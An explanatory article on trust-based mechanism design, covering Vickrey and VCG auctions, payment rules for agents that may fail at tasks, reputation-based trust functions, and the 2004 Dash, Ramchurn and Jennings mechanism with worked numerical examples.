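# Trust-based mechanism design: using reputation to make self-interested agents truthful

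## Truthful mechanisms and reputation scores: the background

Trust-based mechanism design is a set of methods for allocating tasks among self-interested agents when some of them may fail at the work. The agents can be firms, people, or computer programs that act for either. The methods draw on two fields that developed separately. Mechanism design, a branch of microeconomics, studies how to write rules under which agents do best by revealing what they privately know. Research on trust and reputation studies how to estimate from past dealings whether an agent will do what it has promised. Much of this research is by computer scientists interested in networks where programs deal with strangers.

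### What a mechanism is

*Trust-Based Mechanisms for Robust and Efficient Task Allocation* (Ramchurn, Mezzetti and colleagues, 2009) uses the running example of a film-graphics company that wants a batch of images rendered and several data centres that could render them. The company is the requester and the data centres are the performers. Each performer knows what the job would cost it, but the company does not. An agent's private information is called its type, which here is a single number, the cost. In richer settings, the type also includes what the agent values and what it believes about the reliability of others.

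A mechanism has a centre, the party that collects reports from the agents, chooses the allocation and makes the payments. In the rendering example, the company is the centre. Each performer reports a cost, which may be true or false. Based on these reports, an allocation rule determines who does the job and a payment rule determines the payments. A performer's utility is the payment it receives minus the cost of the work it does. Economists call this quasi-linear utility.

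In a direct mechanism, agents report their types. The revelation principle lets theorists consider only direct mechanisms, because whatever a more elaborate mechanism achieves in equilibrium, some direct mechanism also achieves with truthful reports. Dash (2006), in the thesis *Distributed Mechanisms for Multi-Agent Systems*, illustrates this with the English auction, where the price climbs until one bidder is left. Its direct counterpart is the Vickrey auction, in which bidders submit sealed bids and the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. The principle shows what is possible in theory, but it does not guarantee that the centre can carry out the computation.

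The payments are a way around the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem. It shows that when agents can have any preferences over three or more outcomes, the only rules under which telling the truth is always best are dictatorial ones, which always choose a single agent's favourite outcome. Mechanism designers usually avoid this result by assuming quasi-linear utility, which lets the centre use money to offset exactly what an agent would gain by lying.

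Designers judge a mechanism by several properties. It is efficient if it picks the allocation with the highest total value minus cost. Payments don't affect this total because they only move money between parties. It is individually rational if no agent expects to lose by taking part. It is budget balanced if the agents' payments sum to zero, so no money comes in from outside or leaves the group.

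A mechanism is incentive compatible if reporting one's true type is a best strategy. Under dominant-strategy incentive compatibility, truth is best whatever the other agents report, so an agent needs no beliefs about them. The weaker condition, ex-post Nash incentive compatibility, requires truth to be best only when the others are truthful, whatever their true types are. An agent then doesn't need to guess the others' costs, but it does have to believe that they are honest.

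Dash illustrates the difference between the two with a Vickrey auction run over several rounds. Bidding straightforwardly in each round is a best reply to rivals who do the same, but not to a rival who will bid up to a million dollars once the price reaches a certain figure. Against that rival, an agent would do better to jump past the figure. Bayesian-Nash equilibrium is weaker than both, because each agent's strategy is only best on average, given correct beliefs about how the others' types are distributed. An example is the ordinary sealed-bid auction, in which the winner pays its own bid. If three bidders have values spread evenly between 0 and 1, each should bid two-thirds of its value, but that bid may be wrong if the values are distributed differently.

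### A reverse auction with guaranteed completion

Suppose the finished images are worth 300 to the company, three data centres (performers 1, 2 and 3) have costs of 100, 150 and 200, and whoever gets the job is certain to complete it. The company runs a reverse Vickrey auction. Each performer submits a sealed bid, the lowest bid wins, and the winner receives the amount of the second-lowest bid. If everyone bids truthfully, performer 1 wins, receives 150, and makes a profit of 50. The company gains 300 − 150 = 150. The total gain is 200, the most any allocation could produce.

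Performer 1 might hope to do better with a different bid. The table shows what happens when the other two bid their true costs.

| Performer 1's bid | Winner | Payment to performer 1 | Profit of performer 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | performer 1 | 150 | 50 |
| 100 (true cost) | performer 1 | 150 | 50 |
| 149 | performer 1 | 150 | 50 |
| 151 | performer 2 | 0 | 0 |

Performer 1's bid determines whether it wins but not how much it is paid for winning. Bidding higher therefore brings no extra money and risks losing a profitable job. Bidding lower doesn't help performer 1 either, and in other cases it can cause a loss. For example, if performer 2 bids 90, it wins and receives 100 for work that costs it 150.

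The same reasoning applies with other numbers. A winning performer is paid *m*, which is the lowest rival bid, or 300 if no rival bids below the company's own value. A performer therefore wants to win exactly when its cost is below *m*, which is when a truthful bid wins. This holds whether or not the rivals are honest, so bidding truthfully is a dominant strategy.

Paying the winner its own bid would change the bids, so it might not be cheaper. Performer 1 would earn nothing by bidding 100, so it would try to bid just under 150, but it would have to guess that figure. If it guessed 155, the job would go to performer 2, and the work would cost 50 more than necessary.

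The guarantee is only that no agent gains by lying alone. *Trust in multi-agent systems* (Ramchurn, Huynh and Jennings, 2004) points out that bidders in a Vickrey auction can collude, and that the auction does nothing to keep the auctioneer honest, since only the auctioneer sees all the bids. In the rendering example, performer 2 could agree to bid 200, which would raise performer 1's payment from 150 to 200 and give the two of them an extra 50 to share. The company could falsely announce that the second-lowest bid was 110 and save 40.

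### The general rule and its cost

The auction is a special case of the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves mechanism, or VCG mechanism, which William Vickrey, Edward Clarke and Theodore Groves developed between 1961 and 1973. It can handle many tasks and many requesters at once. Every agent reports what each possible allocation would be worth to it, with costs counted as negative values. The centre picks the allocation *K\** with the highest total reported value. It then pays each agent *i* the difference that *i*'s presence makes to everyone else:

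payment to *i* = (total reported value of *K\** to the others) − (highest total the others could reach without *i*)

If the result is negative, agent *i* pays the centre that amount. "Without *i*" means the comparison includes only allocations in which *i* does no work. Otherwise, the others' best plan might have *i* working for them without its cost being counted.

For performer 1 in the auction, the first term is the company's 300. The second is 300 − 150 = 150, the most the others could get by using performer 2 instead. Performer 1 is therefore paid the difference, which is 150, as before. For performer 2, who loses the auction, both terms equal 300 − 100 = 200, so the payment is zero.

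Truthful reporting is a dominant strategy here. Agent *i*'s utility is its own true value for the chosen allocation, plus the others' reported value for it, minus the second term of the payment. That payment term does not depend on *i*'s report, so *i* wants the centre to maximise the sum of the two values. The centre maximises the same sum, but with *i*'s reported value in place of its true one. If *i* reports truthfully, the centre therefore maximises the sum *i* cares about, whatever the others report.

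The VCG mechanism does not guarantee a balanced budget. The rendering example doesn't show this, because the company is also the centre and pays the bill itself. Suppose instead that the company is an ordinary agent with a private value of 300, and a separate centre handles the payments. The rule charges the company 100, because its presence costs the others that much in performer 1's work. Performer 1 still receives 150, so the centre is 50 short.

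Dash sets out two theorems that explain why no payment rule removes the problem in general. Leonid Hurwicz showed that no mechanism can be efficient, budget balanced and truthful in dominant strategies at once, even with quasi-linear utilities. If the designer accepts the weaker requirement of truthfulness in Bayesian-Nash equilibrium, a mechanism due to Claude d'Aspremont and Louis-André Gérard-Varet is both efficient and budget balanced, but some agents may expect to lose by joining, which violates individual rationality. Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved that even under this weaker requirement, efficiency, budget balance and individual rationality cannot all hold at once. Dash starts from the VCG mechanism, accepting a possible deficit in return for efficiency, individual rationality and truthfulness in dominant strategies.

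### Confidence, reputation and trust

The survey by Ramchurn and colleagues describes two approaches to trust. Auctions of this kind work at the system level, where the rules leave agents no way to gain by misbehaving. At the individual level, an agent forms its own beliefs about how honest or reliable a partner is, and acts on them. Trust in this second sense is a belief that the other party will do what it says, even when it could gain more by breaking its word.

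Such a belief can draw on two kinds of evidence, which Ramchurn, Jennings and colleagues (2004) call confidence and reputation in *Devising a Trust Model for Multi-Agent Interactions Using Confidence and Reputation*. Confidence comes from an agent's own past dealings with a partner, while reputation comes from the experiences of others in the community. Trust combines the two. Usage varies, and the survey in places uses "trust" for direct experience alone, but trust-based mechanisms adopted this three-way division.

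The main reason to combine requesters' reports is that a requester with little experience of a performer can learn from one with more. Suppose one requester has seen a performer succeed at 6 of 10 tasks, and another has seen it succeed at 45 of 50. Pooling the records gives 51 successes in 60, an estimated probability of success of 0.85. Averaging the two success rates equally gives 0.75, and if the first requester puts four-fifths of the weight on its own experience, the estimate is 0.66. The estimate therefore depends on the centre's trust function, the rule that turns several agents' reports into one estimate.

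One good reason not to simply pool reports is that requesters may disagree about what counts as success. In the 2009 paper by Ramchurn and colleagues, one data centre sincerely believes its images were good enough for a feature film, but the film company disagrees. The probability of success therefore has to be the probability of meeting the requester's own standard, and a report from someone with similar standards deserves more weight.

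Missing reports are harder to deal with than differing ones. The survey describes how eBay, the online auction site, added up ratings of +1 and −1 and ignored transactions that nobody rated. If disappointed buyers tend to keep quiet, the total makes the seller look better than they are. Bin Yu and Munindar Singh addressed this with a model that records silence as uncertainty, but the model assumes that every witness is honest. Michael Schillo and colleagues dropped that assumption and had each agent learn over time how likely each witness is to lie. Sandip Sen and colleagues also found that agents could learn to cope with liars, but the method failed when there were fewer than a certain number of witnesses.

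### What a score can do

A reputation score can do two different jobs, and they correspond to two different problems in economics.

One problem is adverse selection, where an agent has a hidden quality that it cannot change and others cannot see. George Akerlof described the effect in 1970 using second-hand cars, and it also applies to tasks. Suppose a completed task is worth 300 to the requester. Half the performers always succeed, at a cost of 200, and the other half succeed one time in five, at a cost of 50. An unreliable performer is then worth 60 on average, so a requester who cannot tell the two groups apart expects a value of 180 from a random performer and will pay no more than that. The reliable performers cannot work for 180, so they leave only the unreliable ones in the market, and the gain of 100 from each task they would have done is lost. A reputation score brings them back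 simply by letting requesters identify who is reliable.

The other problem is moral hazard, where the agent chooses how hard to work and nobody can observe the choice. Suppose a performer is paid 150 in advance for a job that costs 100 to do carefully and 40 to do badly. Skimping gains it an extra 60. A record of past honesty does not prevent this by itself, because the performer could still skimp this time. The score can work as a threat, however, if a bad rating would lose the performer future work. Each careful job earns a profit of 50, so losing two later jobs is enough to outweigh the 60 gained by skimping, if the performer does not discount the future too heavily.

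Many real scores are used to some extent both to estimate ability and to deter laziness, but these purposes call for different designs. When ability is fixed, old observations are as useful as new ones, so a long record gives the best estimate. But a long record can make laziness harder to deter, because after a hundred good ratings, a single bad one lowers the average by only about one percentage point, and a performer may decide to accept that loss.

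Trust-based mechanisms were built mainly for the first job. In the 2009 model, each performer has a given chance of success and bears the full cost of an attempt whether or not it succeeds. The performer does not choose how much effort to make.

### The gap between the two fields

The VCG mechanism assumes that whoever receives a task will complete it. Dash lists this as a standard assumption, alongside a trusted centre and performers with enough capacity. To show what goes wrong when this assumption fails, the 2009 paper compares a data centre that charges £10 and always succeeds with one that charges £5 and succeeds one time in ten. An auction on cost alone picks the second, which would need ten attempts on average to succeed once, at a total cost of £50.

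Trust models supply the missing estimate, but they rely on reports from agents who have no particular reason to share them or to be honest. The survey calls it a "relatively strong assumption" that witnesses share their ratings freely. Arbel (2024) makes a related point about consumer reviews, which are a public good because they take the writer effort but benefit other people. The private incentive to review therefore does not match the social value of reviewing, and the reviews that do appear are skewed by who takes part and by what people feel comfortable saying. Schillo's and Sen's agents learn to discount liars, which limits the damage but gives witnesses no reason to tell the truth. Some researchers had begun to pay for honest feedback, but as the 2009 paper observes, their schemes did not specify how the feedback would be used or determine who should get which task.

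In *Trust-based mechanism design*, Dash, Ramchurn and Jennings (2004) set out to close the gap. They define the subject as ordinary mechanism design in which agents also consider how far they trust their counterparts when tasks are allocated. Combining the two fields creates a problem that neither had faced alone, because a report about another agent's reliability now affects who gets work and how much they are paid. In the rendering auction, performer 2 earns nothing when everyone is truthful. If it could persuade the company that performer 1 nearly always fails, it would win the job and make a profit of 50, since it would be paid 200 with performer 3 as the next-best choice.

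## Paying performers according to whether they succeeded

Suppose for now that each performer knows how reliable it is and that nobody else has an opinion about it. Porter, Ronen and colleagues (2002), in *Mechanism Design with Execution Uncertainty*, showed how to make performers reveal what they know. Their journal version, *Fault tolerant mechanism design* (2008), supplies the missing proofs and adds several theorems. In their model, a performer's type consists of its cost and its probability of success. The performer bears the cost whenever it attempts the task, and afterwards everyone can see whether it succeeded. All parties are risk-neutral, so they care only about their average gain.

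Ramchurn and colleagues illustrate the problem with the three data centres from the rendering auction, now with different probabilities of success. The finished images are still worth 300 to the company.

| Performer | Cost | Probability of success | Expected value to the company | Expected welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 0.5 | 150 | 50 |
| 2 | 150 | 0.9 | 270 | 120 |
| 3 | 200 | 1 | 300 | 100 |

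Performer 2 is the efficient choice. An auction on cost alone would pick performer 1 and waste 70 of the possible 120.

### Why the VCG rule fails

The company could try to keep the VCG rule, which pays each agent the difference its presence makes to everyone else. It would ask each performer for its probability of success and count 300 times that probability as the value of hiring that performer. If everyone is truthful, performer 2 gets the job and receives 270 − 100 = 170, a profit of 20.

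But performer 1 can claim that it is certain to succeed. Its reported welfare is then 300 − 100 = 200, so it wins, and the company pays it 300 − 120 = 180 for work that costs 100. The images are worth only 150 on average, so the company loses an average of 30. The other performers have the same reason to exaggerate. If they all claim certainty, the company learns nothing from the reported probabilities and is again running an auction on cost alone.

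The usual proof that VCG is truthful fails because the company's value for hiring performer 1 now depends on something only performer 1 knows. Economists call this interdependent values. In the ordinary auction, a performer's report could change who got the job but not what the job was worth to the company. Here the report also changes the value the company uses to calculate the payment.

### Waiting for the outcome

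Porter and colleagues keep the allocation rule and delay the payment. The company gives the task to the performer with the highest reported expected welfare. It then waits to see what happens and pays the winner, *i*, as follows:

payment if *i* succeeds = *V* − *W*

payment if *i* fails = −*W*

Here *V* is the value of the completed task, and *W* is the highest expected welfare available without *i*, according to the other performers' reports. If no other performer is worth hiring, *W* is zero. If the payment is negative, the performer pays a fine. The table compares this rule with VCG applied to reported probabilities.

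| | VCG on reported probabilities | Payment on the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Performer 1 claims certainty | receives 180, profit 80 | receives 180 or pays 120; average receipt 30, average loss 70 |
| Everyone is truthful, so performer 2 wins | receives 170, profit 20 | receives 200 or pays 100; average receipt 170, average profit 20 |

Performer 1 still gets the job by lying, but it fails half the time, so its average payment is 0.5 × 180 − 0.5 × 120 = 30, which is less than its cost of 100. Performer 2's average payment is 0.9 × 200 − 0.1 × 100 = 170, the same as VCG would have paid it with honest reports.

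In general, if performer *i* has a true probability *p* and a true cost *c*, its expected profit from winning is

*p*(*V* − *W*) + (1 − *p*)(−*W*) − *c* = *pV* − *c* − *W*.

The reported probability does not appear in this formula. How often the performer collects the reward or pays the fine depends on how often it really succeeds. Winning is therefore profitable exactly when the performer's true expected welfare, *pV* − *c*, is greater than *W*, and a truthful report wins in exactly those cases. Since *W* depends only on the rivals' reports, this holds whether or not the rivals are honest. Reporting truthfully is therefore a dominant strategy, for costs as well as probabilities. For example, if performer 3 understated its cost as 170, it would win the job, receive 180 and lose 20.

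Some lies are still harmless because only *pV* − *c* affects the allocation. For example, performer 2 could report a cost of 180 and a probability of 1 without changing anything. The company can rely on getting the right performer, but not necessarily on the reported probability when making other decisions, such as whether to arrange a backup.

The rule also puts all the risk on the performer. If performer 2 succeeds, the company gets images worth 300 and pays 200, and if performer 2 fails, the company gets no images but collects 100. The company is 100 better off either way, as if it had sold the project to performer 2 for 100. Nine times out of ten, performer 2 makes 50, and the other time it loses 250. The mechanism counts as individually rational because performer 2's average profit is positive, but a small firm might well refuse such a deal. Porter and colleagues say they do not know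 how to minimise this risk.

### Why there has to be a fine

A gentler rule would reward success and charge nothing for failure. Porter and colleagues point out that this cannot work when attempts are free, because a performer with nothing to lose will always claim that it is certain to succeed. When attempts are costly, a performer that is likely to fail risks losing the cost of its attempt, but this still doesn't separate good performers from bad ones well enough.

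*Matching Tasks to Agents* (Bollini, Castiglioni and Marchesi, 2026) studies success-only payments when the company also cannot see whether the performer tried. It shows that a performer's incentives then depend only on its cost divided by its probability of success, which is the smallest reward that makes an attempt worthwhile. This ratio is 150 / 0.9, or about 167, for performer 2. It is 100 for a careless performer that spends 10 and succeeds one time in ten, so any reward large enough to attract performer 2 will also attract the careless performer, whose expected welfare is only 20. The paper proves that under any truthful success-only mechanism, lowering a performer's ratio cannot reduce its chance of getting the job. Success-only payments therefore cannot always produce the efficient allocation. Under the rule with fines, the careless performer would lose 100 on average by outbidding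 performer 2.

The conflict disappears in special cases. In *Mechanism Design for Scheduling with Uncertain Execution Time*, Conitzer and Vidali (2014) consider machines that take turns at a computing job, each knowing only its chance of finishing in its next unit of time. Every unit costs the same, so the machine most likely to finish next is both the efficient choice and the one with the lowest cost per success. The machine that finishes receives a payment equal to the expected time the others would still have needed. The rest receive nothing, but no machine ever pays a fine. The guarantee is weaker, since truth is a best strategy only if the other machines are truthful. The mechanism also requires that a machine's chance of finishing never rise as it works.

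### Several tasks

With one task, the mechanism of Porter and colleagues is truthful in dominant strategies, efficient, and individually rational for performers, and the company never expects to lose. The same holds for several tasks if they are independent and their total value is the sum of their separate values, because the company can in effect apply the single-task rule to each one.

When tasks are worth more together than apart, an efficient mechanism can pay performers more than the project is worth. Suppose a company needs both images and a soundtrack, which are worth 3 together and nothing separately. One performer can make only the images, the other can make only the soundtrack, and both are certain to succeed. Each has a cost of either 0 or 2. If the image-maker's cost is 2 and the other's is 0, the project is still worth doing, so an efficient mechanism must hire both and pay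 the image-maker at least 2. An image-maker whose cost is 0 could claim that it is 2, so it must receive at least 2 as well. The same argument applies to the soundtrack. When both costs are 0, the company therefore pays at least 4 for something worth 3. The rule of Porter and colleagues pays even more in this case, 3 to each performer, because the project would be worthless if either were missing.

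Neither performer can fail in this example, so uncertainty doesn't cause the impossibility. Porter and colleagues acknowledge that earlier results on buying routes through networks already implied it.

Uncertainty causes a new problem when one task cannot start until another has succeeded. Suppose a parcel is worth 20 to its sender if it arrives, and each attempt to carry it costs 1. Carrier A owns the first leg of a two-leg route and a direct route that works one time in ten. Carrier B owns the second leg. Each leg works half the time. The centre picks the two-leg route, pays B 18 if the parcel arrives and charges B 2 if it doesn't. B's average profit is 2.5.

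But if A's first leg never works and A has lied about it, B will pay 2 every time without even touching the parcel. If B knew this, it would do better to report that its own leg was useless, so that the centre chose the direct route and B paid nothing. B's best report now depends on whether A is honest. The mechanism is truthful only in the ex-post Nash sense, and Porter and colleagues prove that in the general case nothing stronger is possible. Their results are:

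| Value of the tasks | Can one task hold up another? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of separate values | No | One mechanism has all four properties |
| Any combination | No | No mechanism has all four; theirs has all except the company's protection from loss |
| Sum of separate values | Yes | No mechanism has all four |
| Any combination | Yes | Even if the company may lose, no mechanism has the other three; theirs has them if truth need only be ex-post Nash |

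The impossibility theorems state that, whenever there are at least two performers and two tasks, no mechanism works for every possible set of costs and probabilities. A mechanism may still work for particular costs and probabilities.

The company can avoid much of the difficulty if it can find out each performer's actual cost after the work. It then reimburses that cost and gives every performer a small share of the realised welfare. With shares of 1 per cent in the rendering example, each performer gains 1.50 if performer 2 succeeds and pays 1.50 if it fails. The company keeps 116.40 of the expected 120. Porter and colleagues prove that this scheme is efficient, individually rational and truthful in ex-post Nash equilibrium, and that the company does not expect to lose, even when tasks depend on one another. But the incentives are weak. Falsely claiming certainty would reduce performer 1's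 average bonus only from 1.20 to 0.50, and almost any outside benefit from getting the job would outweigh that loss.

### Failing on purpose

So far we have assumed that a performer that takes the job always tries to do it. Under VCG with reported probabilities, performer 2 would have no reason to try, because it would receive its 170 either way. Paying according to the outcome also gives it a reason to try. If it doesn't try, it avoids the cost of 150 but is certain to lose 100 to the fine, whereas if it tries, it makes 20 on average after that cost.

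In 2002 Porter and colleagues said that all their results would hold under deliberate failures of this kind. The 2008 version makes an exception for tasks that depend on one another, because a performer might fail an early task to avoid the cost of a later one. Zhang and de Weerdt studied that case in *Creating incentives to prevent intentional execution failures* and found that no efficient mechanism is truthful in dominant strategies, even if the centre can detect every refusal to work. If a performer refuses to work, their mechanism fines it at least as much as it could have gained, and compensates the others. The mechanism is truthful in ex-post Nash equilibrium but assumes that every failure is deliberate. They leave open the case where failures can be either deliberate or accidental, because an observer cannot tell the two apart.

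### A contract for a single exchange

The mechanism of Porter and colleagues needs no track record, so it could work among strangers who will never meet again. Huberman, Wu and Zhang (2005), in *Ensuring Trust in One Time Exchanges*, pursued the same goal with only one provider, where no rival bids set the price. They argue that reputations take too long to build to help in a single exchange or with a new provider.

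In their contract, the provider first announces a probability of success, *q′*. The user pays a premium *g* in advance, and if the service fails, the provider pays compensation *h*. One version sets

*g* = *c₁* + 2*kq′* − *kq′*² and *h* = 2*kq′*,

where *c₁* is at least the provider's cost and *k* is a positive number. If the true probability is *q*, the provider's expected income is

*g* − (1 − *q*)*h* = *c₁* + *kq*² − *k*(*q′* − *q*)².

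Only the last term depends on the announcement, and it is zero when the provider tells the truth. Any error costs the provider *k* times the square of the error.

Suppose the company offers performer 2 this contract with *c₁* = 150 and *k* = 100. If performer 2 announces its true success probability of 0.9, it receives a premium of 249 and owes 180 if it fails, for an average of 231. Announcing 1 raises the premium to 250 but also raises the compensation to 200, for an average of 230. Announcing 0.5 gives an average of 215. For services that must almost never fail, Huberman and colleagues propose a logarithmic version, where each extra nine in the promised reliability (0.99, 0.999 and so on) adds the same amount to the compensation, so a performer that promised certainty would owe an unlimited sum if it failed.

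Unlike in the auction, any misstatement of the probability lowers the provider's expected payment under this contract, so the user can trust the announced figure. However, the contract takes the provider's cost as given and does not choose between providers. With these numbers, the company gains only if the true probability is above about 0.63, so it would like to turn away anyone who announces less. If it did, performer 1, whose true probability is 0.5, would do better to announce 0.64. It would be paid 173 on average for work that costs it 100, and the company would lose 23 on average. The contract gives a provider reason to be honest once it has the job, but only the auction does so while the announcement still decides who gets the job.

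### Honest mistakes and different standards

Both schemes require performers to report their probability of success, which they may not know. Suppose performer 2 believes its probability is 0.9, but it is really 0.6. It wins the job and loses 70 on average. The company still ends up with 100 each time, provided that performer 2 can pay the fine, but expected welfare is 30 instead of the 100 that performer 3 would have produced. Now suppose performer 2's probability really is 0.9, but it believes it is 0.8. Performer 3 gets the job and expected welfare falls by 20. This mistake is harder to spot because performer 2 never makes the attempt that might have corrected it.

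Errors of this kind can make outcomes much worse in related problems. In *Mechanism design with uncertain inputs*, Feige and Tennenholtz consider players who want their jobs finished by a common deadline but are unsure how long the jobs will take. A truthful mechanism could achieve the best possible result if the players knew, but with even a little uncertainty, no mechanism can guarantee any fixed fraction of that result.

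Self-assessment is still useful if it contains something the company doesn't already know. *MarketBench* (2026), a study of AI agents that bid for work, argues that when contracts pay only on success, bidding adds little if an agent's estimate is just a noisy version of its known average success rate, but can improve the allocation of tasks if the agent knows even slightly more than the company about how well a particular task suits it.

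*Efficient Task Collaboration with Execution Uncertainty* (Zhao, Ramchurn and Jennings, 2015) proves that outcome-based payment is truthful in general only if everyone is risk-neutral. Suppose the company dislikes uncertainty and values a 0.9 chance of getting the images at 243 instead of 270. Performer 2 then offers 243 − 150 = 93, so performer 3, which offers 100, should get the job. But performer 2 can win by claiming it is certain to succeed. It still receives 200 on success and pays 100 on failure, so it makes its usual 20 on average. Zhao and colleagues leave open what to do in such cases.

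Finally, the company and the data centre may judge the same work by different standards. If nine in ten jobs meet the data centre's standard but only six in ten meet the company's, the calculation is the same as for an honest mistake, but the data centre will feel cheated when it has to pay. It may even be right to suspect the company, which gains 100 by accepting performer 2's images but would gain 400 if it could reject good images, use them anyway and collect the fine. Porter and colleagues avoid such disputes by assuming that everyone agrees on the outcome. Their mechanism also accepts only each performer's own report about itself, so a company that has repeatedly seen a data centre fail has no way to use that evidence.

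## The 2004 mechanism of Dash, Ramchurn and Jennings

The mechanism that Dash and colleagues proposed in 2004 lets a company use what it has observed about a performer. Every agent rates itself and the agents it has dealt with, and the centre combines the ratings before deciding who gets the work. Dash and colleagues describe the mechanism as efficient, individually rational and incentive compatible.

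Ramchurn (2005), in *Multi-Agent Negotiation Using Trust and Persuasion*, sets out the mechanism in full and calls it the first efficient reputation mechanism that gives agents a reason to reveal their impressions of others truthfully. Earlier schemes needed stronger assumptions. One by Chrysanthos Dellarocas required every seller to be a monopolist and every buyer to deal with a given seller at most once. Another, by Radu Jurca and Boi Faltings, worked only if most agents were already honest. Dash presented the mechanism again in 2006, with the same payment rule but some changes to the model.

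### From ratings to an allocation

In Ramchurn's version, any agent can both request tasks and perform them. The mechanism has five steps:

1. Every agent sends the centre its ratings. A rating is a number between 0 and 1, the performer's probability of success as the rater has experienced it. In the simplest case it is the average level of success in past dealings. An agent can leave out performers it has never dealt with.
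2. Every requester sends the centre its trust function.
3. Requesters report what their tasks are worth to them, and performers report their costs.
4. The centre applies each requester's trust function to the ratings. It then picks the allocation with the highest total expected value minus cost.
5. The centre announces the allocation and the payments.

Each requester has its own trust function so that it can favour ratings from agents with similar standards. In Ramchurn's example, a Ferrari owner would give more weight to another Ferrari owner's rating of a garage than to a rating from someone who drives a Robin Reliant, a cheap three-wheeled car.

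The mechanism works with any trust function that meets two conditions. The function must take the requester's own rating and the other agents' ratings and return a number between 0 and 1. It must also rise whenever a performer's observed success rises. Ramchurn says the second condition is necessary for efficiency and takes it from work by the economist James Mirrlees.

A weighted average with positive weights meets both conditions, but some functions that look sensible don't. Suppose a requester averages the ratings but discards any that is far above the rest, in case it is a lie. Ratings of 0.5, 0.5 and 0.6 give an average of 0.53. If the third rater has better experiences and raises its rating to 1, the requester discards it and the average falls to 0.5. The 2009 mechanism does not need this condition.

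### An example with four agents

Ramchurn and Dash both use an example in which agent 4 wants a task done that is worth 210 to it. Agents 1, 2 and 3 could do the task at costs of 40, 80 and 50. Agent 4's trust function is an average of the ratings given by agents 1 to 4, weighted 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.4. The table shows the honest ratings.

| Performer | Cost | Agent 1's rating | Agent 2's rating | Agent 3's rating | Agent 4's rating | Trust | Expected welfare |
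|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | 40 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.525 | 0.50 | 65 |
| Agent 2 | 80 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 130 |
| Agent 3 | 50 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.95 | 0.87 | 132.7 |

For agent 3, the calculation is 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.95 = 0.87. The tables in both theses show 0.86, but the payment calculations use 0.87. Agent 3's expected welfare is then 0.87 × 210 − 50 = 132.7, slightly more than agent 2's.

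The ordinary VCG mechanism ignores the ratings and gives the task to agent 1, the cheapest. Since agent 1 succeeds only half the time, this wastes more than half of the possible welfare.

The centre could instead rely on the trust scores and pay the winner using Porter and colleagues' rule. Agent 3 would get the task, receive 210 − 130 = 80 if it succeeded and pay 130 if it failed. On average it would receive 52.7, a profit of 2.7.

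But now agent 2 can gain by underrating agent 3. If it lowers its rating of agent 3 from 0.8 to below about 0.736, agent 3's expected welfare appears to be less than 130, and agent 2 wins. If it lowers the rating to 0, trust in agent 3 falls to 0.71 and agent 3's apparent welfare to 99.1. Agent 2 then receives 210 − 99.1 = 110.9 for work that costs it 80, and it never pays the fine because it never fails.

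In Porter and colleagues' mechanism, the amount subtracted from the winner's pay depended only on what its rivals said about themselves, whereas here it depends partly on the winner's ratings of its rivals. The centre can't check these ratings because they summarise private experience, and two honest agents may have had different experiences with the same performer.

In this case, agent 2's lie reduces expected welfare by only 2.7. Such a lie could do more damage, because agent 2's rating can change agent 3's expected value by 0.2 × 0.8 × 210 = 33.6. Agent 2 could therefore take the task even if its own expected value were 33 lower than agent 3's.

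### The payment rule

Dash and colleagues responded by removing the effect of an agent's own ratings from its payment. The rule is

payment to *i* = *M* − *D*.

*M* is the VCG payment to *i*, calculated from expected welfare. The comparison without *i* also leaves out *i*'s ratings. *D* measures how much *i*'s ratings changed the result. To find it, the centre recalculates the best allocation without those ratings, while still letting *i* work, and subtracts the new allocation's expected welfare from the chosen allocation's.

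For agent 3, *M* is 182.7 − 130 = 52.7. Without agent 3's ratings, the remaining weights add up to 0.9, so the centre scales them up to total 1. Trust in agent 3 becomes 0.867 and its expected welfare becomes 132. *D* is therefore 132.7 − 132 = 0.7. Agent 3 receives 52 and makes a profit of 2.

The next table also shows what happens to agent 2. Without agent 2's ratings, trust in agent 3 is 0.8875, and its expected welfare is about 136.4.

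| Case | *M* | *D* | Payment | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 3, when everyone is truthful | 52.7 | 0.7 | 52 | 2 |
| Agent 2, when everyone is truthful | −3.7 | −3.7 | 0 | 0 |
| Agent 2, after rating agent 3 at 0 | 73.6 | −6.4 | 80 | 0 |

Agent 2 can still win the task by lying about agent 3, but it receives only its cost of 80, so the lie earns it nothing.

The formula simplifies to show why. The agent that does the work receives

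its reported cost + (best expected welfare without *i*'s ratings − best expected welfare without *i* at all).

The part in brackets is a bonus for what the agent adds as a worker. It uses only other agents' ratings, so an agent cannot change its bonus by changing its own ratings. For agent 3, the bonus is 132 − 130 = 2. For agent 2, it is zero because the others' ratings favour agent 3.

The bonus also seems to remove any gain from reporting a false cost. If agent 3 claimed a cost of 51 instead of 50, its bonus would fall from 2 to 1, so its total payment would still be 52. The bonus is never negative, because adding a possible worker cannot reduce the best expected welfare. A truthful agent therefore never expects to lose by taking part, so the mechanism is individually rational.

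### Learning who is reliable

The description so far takes the ratings as given, but in practice agents have to learn them. Dash and colleagues simulated the mechanism with learned ratings, and Ramchurn reports the details. In each of 500 successive allocations, six agents each had one task to do. Their values and probabilities of success came from a uniform distribution, and all tasks cost the same. After each round, every agent learned how well each task had gone and updated its ratings. The results are averages over 200 runs.

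The performers' ratings of themselves were biased. The simulation varied how much weight the requesters' trust functions gave to these self-ratings, and the labels 0.25 and 0.5 on two of the variants show that weight. The version labelled simply "TBM", for trust-based mechanism, gave them no weight. The fault-tolerant mechanism of Porter and colleagues relied on them entirely. The table gives the long-run expected value of the allocations as a share of the best possible.

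| Mechanism | Long-run value |
|---|---|
| Trust-based, no weight on self-ratings | 1 |
| Trust-based, weight of 0.25 on self-ratings | 0.94 to 0.97 |
| VCG, ignoring reliability | 0.909 |
| Trust-based, weight of 0.5 on self-ratings | 0.84 to 0.86 |
| Fault-tolerant mechanism | 0.8 |

The trust-based mechanism took 116 rounds to reach the optimum, while the fault-tolerant mechanism settled at 0.8 after 82 rounds. When self-ratings were unbiased, all the mechanisms that used ratings reached the optimum.

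With enough bias, ignoring reliability altogether can be better than giving half the weight to what performers say about themselves. Ramchurn calls a weight of 0.5 an extreme case that most trust models would never use. The exact figures mean little because they depend on the size of the bias, which neither thesis reports.

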